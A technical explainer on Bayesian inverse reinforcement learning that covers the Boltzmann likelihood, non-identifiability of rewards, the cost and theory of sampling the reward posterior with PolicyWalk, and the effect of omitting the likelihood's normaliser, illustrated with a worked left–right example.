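# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: sampling cost, choice of likelihood and constraint inference

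## What does Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning compute?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour and a model of its environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. IRL is useful when nobody can specify the reward well, or when researchers want to know the reward itself. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications such as learning helicopter manoeuvres from an expert pilot, predicting taxi routes, and teaching robots to avoid bumping into people by using recorded walks.

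Bayesian IRL computes a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts from a prior distribution, which is what the observer believes before seeing any behaviour, and updates it with each observed choice. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced the approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their model of the demonstrator (the observed agent) is still the standard one. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use it unchanged in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also give two reasons for wanting a distribution rather than a single best guess. Several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, however much of it is observed, and a limited set of demonstrations adds further uncertainty.

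### Decision processes and the left–right example

The environment in IRL is usually a Markov decision process. It has n states and a set of actions, and a transition function T(s,a,s′) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function R attaches a number to each state. (Other authors let the reward depend on the action or the next state too; Ramachandran and Amir keep to states, because demonstrations typically carry little information about the value of actions.) A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards, so that an agent passing through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a return of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

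A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Most of the calculations in Bayesian IRL go through the quantity Q*(s,a;R), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, under reward R. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a;R) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) · max_a′ Q*(s′,a′;R)

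Q* appears on both sides of the equation, so computing the Q* values for a reward requires solving a system of equations. A common way to solve this planning problem is to apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

The following example is an illustration, not a published experiment, and is small enough to solve by hand from the definitions. An agent starts in a state with reward 0 and can go "left" or "right". The actions lead to two absorbing states, which the agent never leaves, with rewards r_L and r_R between −1 and 1. Each action reaches the state on its own side with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

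An agent in an absorbing state with reward r collects r(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10r. Going right therefore has the value 0.9 × (0.8 × 10r_R + 0.2 × 10r_L), and the same sum with the probabilities swapped gives the value of going left:

Q*(right) = 7.2 r_R + 1.8 r_L

Q*(left) = 1.8 r_R + 7.2 r_L

The gap between them is 5.4(r_R − r_L).

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the agent acts optimally and always goes right, an observer learns only that r_R is at least as large as r_L. The values r_R = 0.5, r_L = 0 fit this behaviour, but so do r_R = −0.1, r_L = −0.9, where both destinations are bad but the left one is worse. Even r_R = r_L = 0 fits, since an indifferent agent may always go right. A reward like this, under which every policy is optimal, is called trivial. It is consistent with any behaviour, so it doesn't explain why the agent goes right.

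Many reward functions can explain the same policy, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They dealt with it by preferring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. Ramachandran and Amir took a different approach. In their example, the demonstrator keeps returning to a state s₁, where its preferred action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of the three states would explain this behavior. Because there is little evidence to favor one explanation over the others, they argued, the observer should keep all three and assign each a probability.

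More data does not remove the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same, for several kinds of demonstrator and assuming unlimited observations. One such change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The added terms cancel along any path except for one that depends only on the starting state, so they favour no action over another. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case.

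How much ambiguity remains also depends on what the observer assumes about the demonstrator. An IRL method needs a behavioural model, a rule linking rewards to choices. In Bayesian IRL, this model is the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations given a reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) stresses that any simple behavioural model will be partly wrong about people.

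### The model of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir start from k observed state-action pairs, (s₁,a₁) to (s_k,a_k), and make two assumptions about the demonstrator. The first is that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward, rather than, for instance, trying random actions to learn about the environment. The second is that the demonstrator's policy is stationary, meaning it does not change over time or in response to earlier events. They infer from stationarity that the choices are independent given the reward, so the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices.

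For a single choice they use an exponential rule, which later authors call Boltzmann rationality. Ramachandran and Amir abbreviate its denominator to a single symbol; Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it out:

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s,a;R)) / Σ_a′ exp(αQ*(s,a′;R))

The number α is the rationality coefficient. At α = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as α grows the demonstrator picks the best action more reliably. In between, the demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The denominator is the normaliser, which sums over every action available in that state so that the probabilities add up to one. Its value depends on the reward.

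The Boltzmann rule is slightly odd because it scores each action by Q*, which assumes the agent acts optimally afterwards, even though the modelled demonstrator may err at every step. The maximal causal entropy policy, which Skalse and colleagues analyse alongside the Boltzmann policy, replaces Q* with a "soft" version that accounts for this later randomness.

In the left–right example the formula reduces to

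P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5.4α(r_R − r_L)))

With r_R = 0.5, r_L = 0 and α = 1, the two Q* values are 3.6 and 0.9. Their exponentials are 36.60 and 2.46, so the demonstrator goes right with probability 36.60/39.06, or 0.937. Raising both rewards by 0.2 adds 1.8 to both Q* values and leaves the probability at 0.937.

### Only the product of α and R matters

Ramachandran and Amir note that multiplying every reward by a positive number c leaves the optimal policy unchanged and multiplies every Q* value by c. Since Q* enters the likelihood only as αQ*, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling α. In the example, r_R = 1 and r_L = 0 with α = 0.5 again give 0.937. The likelihood therefore can't distinguish a demonstrator who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly (low α) from one who cares half as much and has twice the α.

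Skalse and colleagues proved that if α is known, the full Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to potential shaping (and, where rewards depend on the next state, up to changes that keep the expected reward of each action the same). The scale of the reward can then be recovered from how often the demonstrator makes mistakes, which is impossible with a perfectly optimal demonstrator. An observer who knows that α = 1 and sees "right" 93.7% of the time over a very long record can conclude that r_R exceeds r_L by 0.5. If α is unknown, the same observer learns only that α(r_R − r_L) is 0.5.

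The same problem arises in other literatures. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers the rewards of competing players, the temperature τ corresponds to 1/α, and multiplying rewards and temperature by the same factor has no observable effect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) covers the corresponding problem for human raters, where estimating the coefficient requires a calibration reward with known values. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the problem by treating α as a fixed parameter, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the probabilities should strictly be conditional on it.

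Fixing α limits the behaviour the model can fit, because the prior usually bounds the rewards. If both rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible difference between them is 2. P(right) can then reach 0.99998 at α = 1, but it cannot exceed 0.75 at α = 0.1, so no permitted reward would fit a demonstrator who goes right 94% of the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) describes the converse problem, in which assuming a larger reward at the goal makes the modelled expert more reliable even though the task is no easier, and the coefficient then needs readjusting.

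### From likelihood to posterior

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior. Writing D for the demonstrations,

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

The goal of Bayesian IRL is to compute the posterior, which is the left-hand side. The environment's transition probabilities would also appear in P(D | R), but they cancel because they do not depend on the reward.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only three pairs of rewards are possible in the left–right example, each with prior probability 1/3. With α = 1, observing "right" once or three times updates these probabilities as follows.

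| r_R and r_L | P(right) | Posterior after one "right" | Posterior after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.937 | 0.625 | 0.868 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.132 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.042 | below 0.001 |

The posterior probability of the trivial reward stays the same after one observation and then falls, because this reward spreads probability over both actions while the demonstrator keeps choosing one. The normaliser produces this effect, so leaving it out changes the posterior.

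With three candidates, P(D) is a sum of three terms. Real rewards vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral with one dimension per state, and it has no closed form except in a few special cases. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from the posterior and average them.

### Sampling by random walk

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples by a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step, the algorithm proposes a reward near the current one and compares their posterior densities. If the proposal has the higher density, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the proposal's density divided by the current reward's density, and stays put the rest of the time. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

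Suppose that in the left–right example we have observed "right" three times, the prior is now uniform over the whole square of reward pairs, and the walk moves in steps of 0.1. At r_R = 0.5, r_L = 0, the likelihood is 0.937³ = 0.823. Lowering r_R to 0.4 reduces the likelihood to 0.721, so the walk accepts that proposal with probability 0.721/0.823, about 0.88. It would always accept the reverse move. P(D) cancels in the ratio because it is the same for both rewards, but the likelihood's normaliser differs between them and does not cancel.

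The walk may take many steps to approach the target distribution. The mixing time is the number of steps it needs before its position is distributed almost as the target, whatever its starting point. For riffle shuffles of a 52-card pack, which are a random walk on orderings, the mixing time is about seven. Mixing is rapid if the mixing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In *Sampling and Integration of Logconcave Functions by Algorithmic Diffusion*, Kook and Vempala (2024) remark that it is relatively easy to design a chain with the right long-run distribution, and that the main challenge is to prove it mixes rapidly.

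Whether a walk mixes rapidly depends on the shape of the target density. If only a narrow or improbable passage joins two regions of high probability, a walk that takes small steps can stay in one for a very long time, and its samples won't reveal the other. Log-concave densities, whose logarithm is concave, have a single peak and no such bottleneck. Examples are the bell curve and a uniform density on a box. Algorithms with polynomial guarantees for sampling log-concave densities go back to Applegate and Kannan in the early 1990s, who used a walk on a fine grid. Ramachandran and Amir adapted this method to rewards and gave a theorem that the walk mixes in polynomial time for a uniform prior.

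### What a sample costs

The running time of Bayesian IRL has three separate sources, and progress on one need not help with the others.

The number of sampling steps depends on the shape of the posterior and how the walk moves. Kook and Vempala's bound for a log-concave density in n dimensions is roughly n³ evaluations of the density, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the density is not too stretched out. When the reward has one free number per state, n is the number of states.

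Each of those evaluations takes a lot of computation because the likelihood of a new reward depends on new Q* values, which require planning. Bajgar and colleagues observed in their 2024 paper that a sampler may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), each call to the planner runs 100 rounds of Bellman updates. At that rate, a walk of 10,000 steps with one call per step would take a million rounds, and a theorem that bounds the number of steps does not bound the planning within each step.

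Computing the normaliser adds work, and how much depends on the likelihood. Under the Boltzmann model, the normaliser is a sum over the actions in each visited state, which has two terms in the left–right example and becomes an integral if the actions are continuous. The maximum entropy (MaxEnt) likelihood gives a whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return, so its normaliser is a much larger sum over every trajectory the demonstrator could have produced. With two actions and 20 steps, there can be 2²⁰ trajectories (more than a million) even in a deterministic environment, and their returns change whenever the walk moves to a new reward.

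## Can the posterior over rewards be sampled in polynomial time?

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the posterior can be sampled in polynomial time under a uniform prior, provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks as the number of states grows. Their proof holds after two small repairs, but the condition on the rewards is so restrictive that the demonstrations can change the prior by no more than a constant factor. For rewards of ordinary size, nobody appears to have proved whether polynomial-time sampling is possible.

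### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, modifies a standard random walk on a grid. *Geometric Random Walks* (Vempala, 2005) describes the standard version, which moves among points whose coordinates are whole multiples of a step size δ. At each step, the walk picks one coordinate at random and proposes raising or lowering it by δ. In the reward problem, a grid point assigns a reward to each of the n states, so a step changes the reward of a single state.

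To decide whether to accept a step, the sampler needs the Q* values of the proposed reward. PolicyWalk avoids planning from scratch each time by carrying along the optimal policy for its current reward:

1. Pick a random grid point R and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, a planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to any action that does better.
2. Propose a random neighbour R̃ of R.
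3. Compute Q^π(s,a;R̃) for every state and action. This is the return under the proposed reward from taking a in s and following the old policy π afterwards.
4. If no action in any state beats the one π chooses, then π is still optimal and these values are the Q* values for R̃. Otherwise, run policy iteration again, starting from π.
5. Accept or reject R̃. On acceptance, keep its optimal policy too. Return to step 2.

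The third step takes little computation because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. If T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π, the values of all the states are (I − γT^π)⁻¹R. Changing one state's reward by δ therefore adds δ times the corresponding column of (I − γT^π)⁻¹ to the values, and the sampler already has that matrix. When the optimal policy changes, the new policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, and Ramachandran and Amir expect a few rounds of policy iteration to find it.

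In the left–right example with steps of 0.1, suppose the walk is at r_R = r_L = 0.1 with the policy "right", and proposes raising r_L to 0.2. Going right would then be worth 1.08 and going left 1.62, so the sampler has to replan and switch the policy to "left". If the demonstrator has gone right three times and α = 1, the likelihood falls from 0.125 to 0.050, and the walk accepts the proposal with probability 0.40. Most steps need no replanning. With rewards between −1 and 1, the grid has 840 pairs of neighbouring points, and a walk with the policy "right" has to replan on only 40 of them.

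### The sampling lemma

PolicyWalk makes each step cheaper but does not reduce the number of steps. To bound that number, Ramachandran and Amir relied on a result about almost log-concave densities from Applegate and Kannan (1991), in *Sampling and Integration of Near Log-Concave functions*. As the 2007 paper quotes it, the lemma concerns a positive function F on the cube in which all n coordinates lie between −d and d. Let f be the logarithm of F. The lemma describes f by two numbers, L and b, where L limits how steep it is:

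|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · max_i |x_i − y_i|

The number b is the near-concavity gap, the most by which f falls short of being concave:

f(λx + (1−λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1−λ)f(y) − b, for every λ between 0 and 1

A log-concave F has b = 0. The lemma states that the grid walk comes within ε of the distribution proportional to F in

O(n²d²L²e^{2b} log(1/ε)) steps.

The gap is the dangerous quantity in this bound, since the number of steps grows exponentially with b but only polynomially with everything else.

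Later work supports the polynomial part. Frieze and Kannan (1999), in *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*, analysed the same walk for exactly log-concave densities. Their bound is of order nD²/δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the diameter of the region and δ is the grid spacing. They suggest a δ of about 1/L, and a cube of half-width d has diameter 2d√n. Substituting both gives n²d²L² up to a constant, though neither paper does this calculation.

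The exponent in e^{2b} also makes sense in terms of conductance, the usual measure of bottlenecks. Suppose the walk starts in a set of grid points that holds at most half of the target probability, at a point drawn in proportion to the target. The conductance φ is the smallest chance, over all such sets, that the walk leaves the set in one step. As Vempala explains, a walk needs about 1/φ steps to cross its worst bottleneck, and from a reasonable start it mixes within order 1/φ² steps.

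Suppose that f is always within b/2 of some concave function. Replacing the concave function with f changes each density value by a factor of at most e^{b/2}. The flow out of a set can fall by that factor and the weight of the set can rise by that factor, so φ falls by a factor of at most e^b, and 1/φ² grows by a factor of at most e^{2b}. *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar comparison for hit-and-run, a walk that jumps to a random point along a random line, and obtains a bound that contains e^{6b}.

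The quoted lemma does not account for the walk's starting point. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) also uses a grid walk on a cube, and its conductance bound gives the same n²d²L² factor. But its step count has a further factor of log(1/π*), where π* is the probability of the least likely grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with n, so this factor adds at least one more power of n. A "warm" start, in which no region begins with more than a constant multiple of its target probability, removes the extra factor. PolicyWalk starts at a random grid point, which is a warm start if the posterior is nearly flat. The 2007 theorem covers only nearly flat posteriors, so the omission does not affect it.

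### The 2007 theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes n states and a uniform prior over rewards between −R_max and R_max. If R_max = O(1/n), PolicyWalk samples the posterior to within error ε in O(n² log(1/ε)) steps.

To prove it, Ramachandran and Amir first drop the prior, which is the same everywhere in the cube. They also drop the likelihood's normaliser as if it were constant. (It depends on the reward, and without it a trivial reward becomes the most probable one, but the theorem survives its return.) The logarithm of what remains is

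f(R) = α Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i;R),

with one term for each of the k observations.

The next step is to bound the gap b. Choose any fixed policy π, and let f_π be the same sum with Q^π in place of Q*. This f_π is linear in R, and it never exceeds f because no policy does better than the optimal one. A return can't be larger in size than R_max/(1−γ), so f is at most αkR_max/(1−γ) and f_π is at least minus that amount. The two functions therefore never differ by more than

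b = 2αkR_max/(1−γ).

For any two rewards R₁ and R₂ it follows that

f(λR₁ + (1−λ)R₂) ≥ f_π(λR₁ + (1−λ)R₂) = λf_π(R₁) + (1−λ)f_π(R₂) ≥ λf(R₁) + (1−λ)f(R₂) − b,

which is the lemma's condition.

That leaves the steepness L. If no state's reward changes by more than x, then no Q* value changes by more than x/(1−γ), so L = αk/(1−γ). The half-width d of the cube is R_max, which makes dL equal to b/2. The lemma's bound then depends only on n, b and ε:

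O(n²b²e^{2b} log(1/ε))

If b stays constant as n grows, this is O(n² log(1/ε)), as the theorem claims.

The printed proof differs from this version in two places. Ramachandran and Amir use N for both the number of states and the number of terms in the sum over observations, so their b contains nR_max where it should contain kR_max. They also bound L by dividing the largest possible change in f by the largest distance between two rewards in the cube, which is of order 1/n, but an upper bound on steepness must also hold for smaller distances. Their result, L = O(n), is still correct when k is proportional to n.

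### The condition concerns observations, not states

Once k is placed correctly, the theorem requires R_max to shrink in proportion to 1/k, for fixed α and γ. This condition does not depend on the number of states. If an observer sees ten choices, for example, R_max can stay the same however many states the environment has. The condition R_max = O(1/n) is not enough when there are many observations. With k = n² observations and R_max = 1/n, the gap is b = 2αn/(1−γ), and the bound grows exponentially with the number of states.

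More data therefore makes the guarantee worse. So does a longer planning horizon, because raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies b by ten.

The proof also uses very little about IRL. If any function's highest and lowest values differ by at most b, then the average of two of its values, minus b, can't be above its minimum, so the function meets the lemma's second condition. The function f has a range of at most b, and no other property of f matters for the gap. In fact, f is convex rather than concave, because each Q* value is the maximum of a set of linear functions of the reward, one per policy.

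The theorem still holds when the normaliser is restored, for the same reason. The reward of the current state cancels out of the comparison between actions, so two Q* values in the same state differ by at most 2γR_max/(1−γ). Over k observations, the logarithm of the full Boltzmann likelihood therefore has a range of at most γb with two actions and less than 2γb with any number of actions. A similar argument shows that its steepness is at most 2L. The constants change, but the number of steps is still O(n² log(1/ε)) if b is constant.

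### A constant gap means a nearly flat posterior

If the log-likelihood varies by at most b over the cube, then the demonstrations are at most e^b times as likely under one reward as under another, so the posterior density is everywhere within a factor of e^b of the prior density. A theorem that requires b to stay constant therefore applies only when the demonstrations carry a limited amount of information about the reward, however many demonstrations there are.

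In that situation the observer can use rejection sampling instead of a random walk. This method draws a reward from the prior and keeps it with probability equal to its likelihood divided by an upper bound on the likelihood. The unnormalised likelihood in the 2007 proof varies by a factor of at most e^b, so the method needs at most e^b draws on average for each reward it keeps. The samples are exact and independent. Each draw requires planning from scratch, which PolicyWalk mostly avoids, but the exponential factor is smaller than the lemma's e^{2b} for any positive b.

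The table gives both factors for α = 1, γ = 0.9 and ten observations. Its last column gives the highest probability of going right that any permitted reward can produce in the left–right example.

| R_max | b | Rejection bound e^b | Factor e^{2b} in the lemma | Highest P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.513 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.746 |
| 1 | 200 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁷³ | 0.99998 |

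Only the top row gives a useful guarantee, but in that row the model can hardly represent a demonstrator with a preference. Even after the demonstrator chooses "right" ten times in a row, the most favourable pair of rewards is only 1.7 times as probable as the least favourable. At R_max = 0.1, the lemma's bound already exceeds 10¹⁷ steps, and the model still can't fit a demonstrator who goes right 80% of the time.

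The size of the grid supports the same conclusion. With the spacing of about 1/L that Frieze and Kannan suggest, the cube is 2R_max·L = b steps wide, so when b is 1, each reward can take about two values. *Vertex and edge expansion properties for rapid mixing* gives a mixing time of O(m²n log²n) for a perfectly flat target on a grid with m points per side. For constant m, this is better than the theorem's n².

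### Rescaling the rewards

Ramachandran and Amir wrote that the condition R_max = O(1/n) is "not really a restriction", because one can compute the posterior mean for small rewards and then multiply it by a constant.

The multiplication at the end is harmless because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The problem arises earlier, when the sampler uses a posterior for shrunken rewards without changing α. Since only the product of α and R matters, this has the same effect as shrinking α. The modelled demonstrator then chooses almost at random, so its choices carry almost no information about the rewards. In the left–right example, dividing r_R = 0.5 and r_L = 0 by 200 lowers the probability of "right" from 0.937 to 0.503.

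Rescaling has a large effect on the posterior mean. If the demonstrator goes right ten times in a row, α is 1, and the prior is uniform over rewards between −1 and 1, numerical integration with the full Boltzmann likelihood gives a posterior mean of about 0.97 for r_R − r_L. Restricting the rewards to between −0.005 and 0.005 and multiplying the resulting mean by 200 gives about 0.09. Both estimates favour going right, but the rescaled one is close to the prior mean of zero. In a larger problem, where one reward has to be weighed against another, such a weak estimate may also lead to a different policy.

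Multiplying α by 200 at the same time would restore the original posterior. It would also restore b, which contains the product αR_max, so the bound would be as large as before.

### A large upper bound is not evidence of slow sampling

The table's figure of 10¹⁷³ comes from using the entire range of the log-likelihood in place of the true near-concavity gap, which can be much smaller. In the left–right example, the full Boltzmann log-likelihood is exactly concave because the demonstrator faces only one choice and the Q* values are linear in the two rewards. The gap is therefore zero even with R_max = 1, where the formula gives b = 200. Rejection sampling is also easy in this example. After ten choices of "right", it keeps about 28% of its draws from the prior.

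That example has just two unknown rewards, and rejection sampling generally does much worse when there are many. But a large b can be harmless in bigger problems too. Suppose the observer has seen the optimal action in every state of some environment and α is extremely large. The formula then gives an enormous gap, but the posterior is close to uniform over the set of rewards that make those actions optimal. Ng and Russell described this set by linear inequalities, so it is convex, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for sampling convex sets.

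Other posteriors may have real bottlenecks. Ramachandran and Amir describe the posterior in IRL problems as "typically multimodal", but several peaks need not slow a walk down if a ridge of nearly equal probability joins them. In their example, the high reward could be at s₁, s₂ or s₃, but dividing it among the three states also explains the behaviour. A proof of slow mixing would need a family of environments and demonstrations for which the walk's conductance falls exponentially as the problem grows. No one appears to have published such a family for PolicyWalk, or a hardness result ruling out every polynomial-time sampler for the Boltzmann posterior. Sampling from arbitrary densities is intractable in general, but this does not show that it is intractable for densities that come from a decision process.

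The experiments are encouraging but limited. Ramachandran and Amir ran PolicyWalk on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and recovered rewards and policies with smaller errors than Ng and Russell's algorithm. For a 16-state environment, they also plotted the sampled rewards for two states alongside true rewards that had produced the same behaviour, and the two distributions looked alike. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) ran a chain of 100,000 steps over 65 reward weights for the Atari game Breakout, with a likelihood based on preferences between trajectories. Plots of three randomly chosen weights "appear to be rapidly mixing". Such plots can reveal that a chain is stuck, but they can't rule out a peak that the chain has never visited. Bajgar and colleagues are also cautious, saying that MCMC for Bayesian IRL produces samples from the true posterior "given enough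 compute".

### Later sampling theory

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the 2007 bound on different grounds. They argue that it does not apply to infinite state spaces and that, for finite approximations, its quadratic growth soon makes it vacuous. The first point is correct for the theorem as stated, since the walk needs one coordinate per state. Quadratic growth is a lesser problem, because a thousand states would contribute a factor of a million, which is far smaller than the exponential factors in the table.

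Advances in sampling since 1991 have mostly improved the polynomial part of the bound. *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) traces the move from grid walks to walks with better guarantees. One of these, Coordinate Hit-and-Run, changes one coordinate at a time, as PolicyWalk does, but has no fixed step size. Several groups have shown that it mixes in polynomial time on convex sets. None of these advances removes the exponential dependence on the gap b. Belloni and colleagues allow a gap, and their bound no longer depends on the steepness L, but for a region that is not too elongated it is of order n³e^{6b}, ignoring logarithms. At b = 20, the exponential factor is about 10⁵².

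With enough data, many posteriors approach a normal distribution, which is log-concave. *On the Computational Complexity of MCMC-based Estimators in Large Samples* (2007) shows that, under the conditions for this convergence, a simple random walk with Gaussian steps mixes rapidly, even though the density may be neither continuous nor log-concave. More data helps the sampler in such problems, while in the 2007 IRL theorem it only increases b.

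It is unclear whether the idea carries over to IRL. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the Boltzmann likelihood unchanged, so the posterior never narrows in that direction, no matter how much data there is. An analysis would have to separate the directions that the data determine from those that only the prior controls. It would also have to handle the kinks in the likelihood at rewards where the optimal policy changes.

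### Langevin methods sample something else

Work on Langevin dynamics does not supply the missing theorem, although it uses the terms "inverse reinforcement learning", "posterior" and "finite-sample bound". Langevin dynamics is a random walk that moves up the gradient of the log-density and adds noise at every step. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) applies it to observations of agents that are still learning. Each agent adjusts a vector of parameters θ by following noisy estimates of the gradient of its expected reward. The observer sees these updates but cannot choose the values of θ at which the agent computes them.

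The observer runs its own Langevin walk using the agent's gradients, giving more weight to those computed near the walk's current position. Krishnamurthy and Yin prove that the walk's samples approach a distribution proportional to exp(βR(θ)), where β is a fixed constant and R(θ) is the expected reward of an agent with parameters θ. The logarithm of the sample density then recovers R up to scale and an additive constant. Their result is asymptotic, so it does not give the number of steps needed for a given accuracy.

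Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, supply such a number. They write the agent's objective as a cost J, so the target is proportional to exp(−βJ(θ)). After m steps of size η, their bound on the distance between the samples and the target is

O(mη√η + exp(−mη))

They measure distance by the 2-Wasserstein metric, roughly the effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other. The exponential term shrinks as the starting point has less influence on the walk, while the other term is the error that accumulates from the finite step size. For an error of about y, one can set mη to log(1/y) and make η small enough to bring the remaining term down to about y. Substituting into their formula gives on the order of log³(1/y)/y² steps.

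The bound does not require J to be convex, so it may apply to posteriors with several peaks, but it does not amount to a polynomial bound in the dimension. Snow and Krishnamurthy reject strong log-concavity of the target as far too restrictive and rely instead on a log-Sobolev inequality, which makes the walk converge to its target at an exponential rate. The O notation hides the algorithm's other parameters, and the rate in a log-Sobolev inequality can be exponentially small when a density has well-separated peaks.

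More importantly, the Langevin walks move through a different space from PolicyWalk's. PolicyWalk samples reward functions, and their spread represents the observer's uncertainty about what the demonstrator wants. The Langevin samples are instead parameter vectors of the agent, and their density traces out a single reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies the method to agents that are themselves Bayesian learners. There the observer reconstructs the agent's posterior over its own parameters given its own data, which has several peaks, rather than a posterior over rewards.

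One could run ordinary Langevin dynamics on the Bayesian IRL posterior. The gradient exists wherever the optimal policy is unique, and it can be computed using the matrix (I − γT^π)⁻¹. But a polynomial-time guarantee would need a bound on how far the posterior is from log-concave, and the only general bound in the 2007 proof is the range b.

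## What happens when the likelihood's normaliser is left out?

Without its normaliser, the Boltzmann likelihood favours rewards that give every action a high value. If the prior is uniform between fixed bounds, the most probable reward function takes the upper bound in every state, whatever the demonstrator did. This mistake is easy to make when following the formulas in the 2007 paper. Replacing the normaliser with its largest term causes the opposite problem, because a reward of zero everywhere then fits any behaviour perfectly.

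### Where the normaliser disappears

Ramachandran and Amir begin with a likelihood of exp(αQ*(s_i,a_i;R))/Z_i for each observed choice. Multiplying the k choices together gives

P(D | R) = (1/Z) exp(α Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i;R)),

where they call Z "the appropriate normalizing constant". When they apply Bayes' rule, they merge Z with P(D) into a single constant Z′. They add that Z′ is hard to compute but that this is not a problem, since a sampler needs only the ratio of two densities.

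That argument works for P(D) but not for Z, which changes with the reward. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, write the denominator out for the full set of demonstrations:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(α Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i;R)) / Π_i Σ_a exp(αQ*(s_i,a;R))

Ramachandran and Amir describe the distribution in their experiments only by citing the equation with Z′, so it is unclear whether their code computed the denominator. Leaving it out would have saved very little computation, because PolicyWalk already computes the value of every action and each denominator requires only one more exponential per action.

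### The highest possible reward always wins

No return can exceed R_max/(1−γ), and a reward of R_max in every state gives every action this return. This reward therefore maximises every term of Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i;R) for any set of demonstrations.

The shape of Q* leads to the same conclusion. Choi and Kim (2011) prove in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Q* is a convex function of the reward, and a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. Q* also never falls when a state's reward rises, because each policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy visits each state, and these weights can't be negative. The top corner is therefore always a maximiser.

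This reward is the only maximiser exactly when, for each state, there is at least one observed choice after which the agent has some chance of visiting that state whatever it does next. The state where the agent makes the choice counts as visited, so there is a single maximiser if the demonstrations include every state. If there is a state that the agent could have avoided after every observed choice, lowering that state's reward does not reduce the unnormalised likelihood, so many rewards maximise it.

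In the left–right example, suppose the demonstrator goes right five times and α = 1. The unnormalised likelihood is exp(36r_R + 9r_L), which increases with both rewards. The table compares it with the full likelihood and with a version that divides by only the largest term of the normaliser.

| r_R and r_L | No normaliser | Largest term only | Full normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | e⁴⁵ | 1 | 0.031 |
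| 1 and −1 | e²⁷ | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 and 0 | e¹⁸ | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.031 |
| −1 and 1 | e⁻²⁷ | e⁻⁵⁴ | about e⁻⁵⁴ |

Without the normaliser, the trivial reward (1, 1) scores e¹⁸ (about 66 million) times as high as (1, −1). With it, (1, −1) scores 32 times as high as (1, 1). The unnormalised form would still have ranked (1, 1) first if the demonstrator had gone left five times instead.

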